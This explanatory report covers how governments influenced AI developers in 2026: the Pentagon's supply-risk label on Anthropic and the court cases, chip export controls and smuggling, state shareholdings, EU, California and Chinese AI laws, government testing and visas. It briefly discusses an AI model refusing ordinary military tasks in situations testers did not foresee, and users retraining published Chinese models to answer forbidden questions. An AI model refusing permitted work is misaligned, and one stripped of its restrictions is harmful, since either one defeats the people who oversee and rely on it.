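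Katsas also argued that although Anthropic can't change a model once the Pentagon is running it, the Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. This is a better argument than the claim about remote control. Lin had noted that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before using it, and nobody had explained why that wasn't enough. Tests would probably catch a model that refused ordinary military tasks but could miss a refusal in a situation the testers had not thought of. But the same is true of every other developer's models, so this argument alone does not justify singling out Anthropic.

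At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed to favor the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented from the September ruling. She thought the 2018 law was about deception and sabotage, and did not apply to a company that openly enforced limits on how customers used its product. She warned that under the majority's ruling, Anthropic's likely replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the label.

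For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the ban on all business with military contractors. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

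### What a small customer could threaten

Anthropic's 2025 agreement allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. Even at the maximum, Pentagon spending would have supplied about 0.15 percent of that annual revenue. The agreement's share was larger when the two sides signed it, but by 2026 Anthropic could have given it up with little effect on revenue.

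The label and the bans were far more dangerous. Anthropic told the California court that they could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they took full effect, at least 20 times the most the Pentagon could have paid it in a year. Anthropic had a reason to make the estimate large, but the government offered no evidence against it. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the label. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

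Most of the Pentagon's leverage therefore came from its power over other companies. A contractor with billions of dollars in military sales would quickly drop Claude if it had to choose between the two. The administration's attempt to extend this power to business unrelated to defense failed in Lin's court, at least for now, but the narrower ban survived in Washington.

Anthropic still refuses to drop the two restrictions, despite the Pentagon's pressure. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, but this doesn't prove that the threat was empty, because Lin had suspended most of the measures in March. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns in its stock market filing of "significant reputational harm" however the cases end, and of customers who might delay or cancel purchases.

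The government also had trouble doing without Anthropic. In April the company announced its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei then met senior White House officials to discuss working together. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA began to use the model. An agency that needs the best available model has few suppliers, which limits how far it can punish one of them.

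The dispute may have had more effect on other developers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place. OpenAI says the military will not use its technology for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, though outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing the full contract. If the contract does include those limits, the Pentagon probably objected mainly to Anthropic's insistence on setting and enforcing them itself.

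*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic is a party to the case, but other companies also have a stake in the ruling. A developer can avoid the Pentagon's terms by not selling to it. But if the ruling stands, a developer that has already sold its models to the Pentagon or its contractors may find it much more expensive to leave after a dispute.

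### Government shareholdings

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, the largest American chipmaker that runs its own factories, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received. Intel said the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters.

One condition was meant to discourage Intel from selling control of its chip factories. If the company's share of them falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. But the government's stake gives officials no say over what the factories make or which AI developers get the chips.

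Foreign state funds have bought shares in AI developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority joined a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. These funds can make a lot of money from their shares, but it is less clear how they could change what the companies build.

A government that bought a tenth of Anthropic's ordinary shares on the stock market could not outvote the founders or choose most of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by a company of its seven founders will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A separate trust will elect most of the directors. Ordinary investors will share the remaining votes, and one class of stock, held mainly by business partners, will have almost no voting rights.

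A government gets more control by bargaining for particular rights than by buying a lot of shares. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2025 the US government approved the sale of U.S. Steel to a Japanese company in return for a "golden share" with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. The government did not have to pay for any stock, because the sale needed its approval.

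## Chips, electricity, law and visas as levers in 2026

Governments can exercise power over AI without paying for any research. Companies need an export license from the US government to sell the fastest AI chips to China, just as the sale of U.S. Steel needed its permission. Governments also decide who may build a data center, connect it to the grid or enter the country to work, and they can pass laws about the models themselves.

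### How the chip controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on October 7, 2022, and tightened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS rates each chip mainly by its "total processing performance", which is its top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a license for export to China.

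The 2022 rule also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. BIS dropped that test in 2023. Nvidia then developed the H20, which stayed within the new limits, but in April 2025 BIS required a license for it too. Ben Buchanan, who helped design the controls in the White House, told ChinaTalk that in hindsight he would have used the 2023 measure from the start.

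Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule limited to exports from the United States would not have covered them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore also claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology, software or equipment, which nearly all chipmakers use. The control works because a few companies dominate each stage of production.

| Stage | Leading companies | Countries |
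|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Making advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

Japan and the Netherlands introduced similar controls on equipment soon after the United States did, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*.

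### The rules in December 2026

BIS loosened some controls in 2026 and tightened others. Until January, its default was to refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, an American laboratory must test samples, and the seller must list any remote users linked to China. The conditions rule out military uses but don't otherwise address what the buyer trains.

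China could refuse chips that Washington had approved, and few arrived at first. Chinese customs officials blocked them, according to reports cited by TIME, and in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each had US permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a shortage temporarily while still aiming to make its own chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's family in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan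 Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The newest rule, which took effect on November 19, mainly restricts chip rentals. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could usually rent one in a foreign data center. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Suppliers also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies already needed licenses to buy chips, as BIS had clarified in May, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

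Such companies can rent chips with a combined score of up to 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, which would need 30 years to supply the 200 million chip-hours in a leading training run, but less than five hours for the 3,264 chip-hours behind the transformer paper's published results. The rule therefore restricts large-scale training and leaves room for research. It also exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts, so it depends partly on what the customer builds, but it sets no conditions on how a model behaves.

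The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also used the controls to reward a partner. Since July 10, a rule (BIS, 2026) has let the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there get advanced chips without a license. This makes the Emirates a more attractive place to build data centers.

### Smuggling and Jensen Huang's testimony

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's total, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made one estimate by starting with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, equal to nearly 300,000 H100s, and allowing for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. It made another by multiplying the likely number of dealers in China by their likely sales,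 which gave a median of about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch puts at about a quarter but thinks could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it imported. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

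Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them to China, and added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). His admission is stronger evidence than his denial, because the admission was awkward for Nvidia and the company could face penalties if it knew about the diversion.

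McGuire (2026) complains in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Huang did not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire, who worked on the controls with Buchanan, draws on the New York Times for Megaspeed's history. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS moved to block sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, Megaspeed passed to a new parent company in Singapore. Four days later it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and little money, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

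Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other suppliers kept selling to it, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker. Aivres can buy chips without a license because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument against the controls was that the government couldn't enforce them, partly because BIS was short of money. He rejected that argument but said he would have strengthened enforcement.

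### What the controls have changed in China

Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay that if they could get enough good chips legally, so the export controls seem to restrict supply.

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, or about an eighth of the world total. This figure is higher partly because it includes chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. BIS restricted this memory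 in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2030 but thinks Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind.

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to chips had been "the primary constraint on China's AI progress". She may be right, but Chinese developers also have much less money than their American competitors, so export controls can't explain the whole gap.

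The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national chip totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips. CSIS thought China had enough to match a 100,000-chip American cluster and possibly much larger ones, although a leading model might need millions of chips by 2030. Some companies had also bought chips before the controls began. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, spent about $180 million on two data centers, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

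A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to look for training methods that need fewer of them, so the controls may have changed the direction of Chinese research as well as slowing it. The US government did not choose that direction, and such methods would make the controls less effective.

### American research and Dutch lithography machines

Only ASML makes machines for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on chips. Three Energy Department laboratories did important early research on the method. But from 1997 a group of companies led by Intel paid them about $250 million to develop it, so private money made up much of the direct funding. ASML joined the group in 1999.

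The United States cannot veto ASML's sales just because it funded some of the research. Under agreements of this kind, the government usually keeps the right to use an invention, but not the right to stop others from exporting it. American export law depends on where a machine's parts, software and technology come from, not on who paid for the research. ASML gets its EUV light sources from Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013, and those American parts give the United States a stronger legal claim than the old research does. The public money may have contributed indirectly to that claim by helping to keep the expertise in California.

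The United States has mostly relied on persuading the Dutch government, which has never let an EUV machine go to China. BIS claimed authority over more foreign chipmaking equipment in December 2024, but it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that an outright ban under American law would have been the more aggressive option. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would also ban the sale of ASML's less advanced immersion machines to China.

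### China's draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry". A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the 23 technologies in advance.

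The draft would affect where Chinese models run and who controls them. A month later, by contrast, the BIS rule of November 19 removed a US control on exporting model weights. The Biden administration had introduced the control in January 2025, and BIS had never enforced it. A control on weights is harder to enforce than one on chips because anyone who has the file can copy it, and many Chinese developers publish their weights.

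### Electricity and building sites

A large AI data center can use a gigawatt of power, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. Its builder needs land, a grid connection and permits, and state and local officials in the United States control much of this.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land. Developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of Asia's busiest data center markets before Singapore cautiously resumed approvals in 2022. The pause shifted construction a short distance and probably did little to change how customers used the data centers. The new location matters more now that advanced chips going to Malaysia need a US license.

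Developers can avoid a slow grid connection by generating their own power. xAI, now part of SpaceX, brought gas turbines to its Memphis data center in 2024 and ran them before it had permits. The county approved 15 of them in July 2025.

The federal government can set conditions on AI developers who build on its land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease sites to developers and require them to evaluate the national security implications of any models they developed there. President Trump revoked that order in July and told agencies to speed up permits. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for data centers and power plants. Biden's condition was an unusual attempt to influence AI models through control of land, but a developer could have avoided it by building on private land.

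Buchanan sees electricity as an American weakness and said China was "just crushing the United States on energy production". But electricity is of limited use without chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

### Laws on AI models

Laws can set conditions on the models themselves. Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, summarize their training data and follow a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training a model of that size would cost about $22 million under the assumptions used earlier. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and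 protect the model from theft.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, but models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses such as hiring software.

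These powers are too new to have much of a record, but an older European case shows how they could work. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their personal data in training. A developer can also stay away, as when Meta said in 2024 that it would not release a new model for images and text in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. A company is more likely to comply when the market is large and the change is easy to make.

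In the United States, the main laws on advanced models come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Most leading developers already published safety policies, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. Developers can still choose most of their own standards, but it is harder for them to drop those standards quietly. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027.

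The Trump administration wants a single national AI policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so whether these laws survive depends on the courts and Congress.

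China's rules affect content most directly. Since August 2023, developers have had to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and check that it refuses at least 95 percent of them. They should also avoid collecting training data from any source where more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful, including political material the government forbids. Regulators had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024. The rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, and users can retrain a published model to answer forbidden questions.

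### Government testing

The British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into computers. Neither began with legal power to make a developer hand over a model or delay its release. They have worked mainly through voluntary agreements with companies.

Their findings can still change a product. In 2025 the American center found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But the company wanted to fix flaws like these anyway, so the case doesn't show how it would respond if the testers asked for a costly delay.

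The American center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also scored DARPA's speech recognition tests. Today's testers have less to offer companies than DARPA did, because developers have their own data and can rank their models publicly. The testers mainly offer expertise that companies lack, including knowledge of classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

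### Visas and foreign researchers

In its *Global AI Talent Tracker* (2024), the think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. Six of the transformer paper's eight authors were born outside the United States, according to Steven Levy's 2024 history of the paper in Wired.

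Companies that need foreign specialists often rely on the H-1B visa, which Congress limits to 85,000 new workers a year, excluding those at universities and some other research institutions. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee for many new applicants from abroad. The fee is small compared with a leading AI researcher's pay, but it is most of what Fei-Fei Li's NSF award provided each year, so it is a bigger obstacle for a university or a start-up than for Google.

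Britta Glennon found in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024) that American multinationals hired about 0.4 workers abroad for every H-1B visa they failed to get. Much of this hiring was in Canada, India and China. Visas therefore affect where people do research more than what they research. A researcher's move can still have large effects later. Hinton's students built AlexNet in Toronto partly because he had left the United States 25 years earlier.

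### Whether these levers outweigh money

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that chips and the equipment for making them were "by far the highest leverage opportunities" he found in government. He helped design the controls and now advises Anthropic and other AI companies, so he isn't neutral, but the comparison with grants supports his claim. Doubling the NSF's AI grants would not force any developer to change its plans, while a BIS rule can block a company's planned data center in another country within days, at little cost to the government and even if the company has never taken public money.

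The case against these levers is that they mostly slow or move the work. Singapore's data centers went to Malaysia, American companies hired abroad when they couldn't get visas for workers, and Chinese companies rented chips they couldn't buy. Buchanan accepts part of this argument, saying that the lead in computing power only "buys us time" and that a government that doesn't use the time gets "zero points". He was talking about the Pentagon's adoption of AI, but the same is true of a government that wants time to make AI safer.

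Delaying a rival can be very useful, especially if the rival would use a model for cyberattacks. But a government that wants to change how a model behaves needs some control over the finished product, as Italy and China had through access to their markets. The United States could use chips this way too, by making licenses depend on safety tests of the models that buyers train. Its current licenses don't require such tests, and buyers would have more reason to turn to Huawei if they did.
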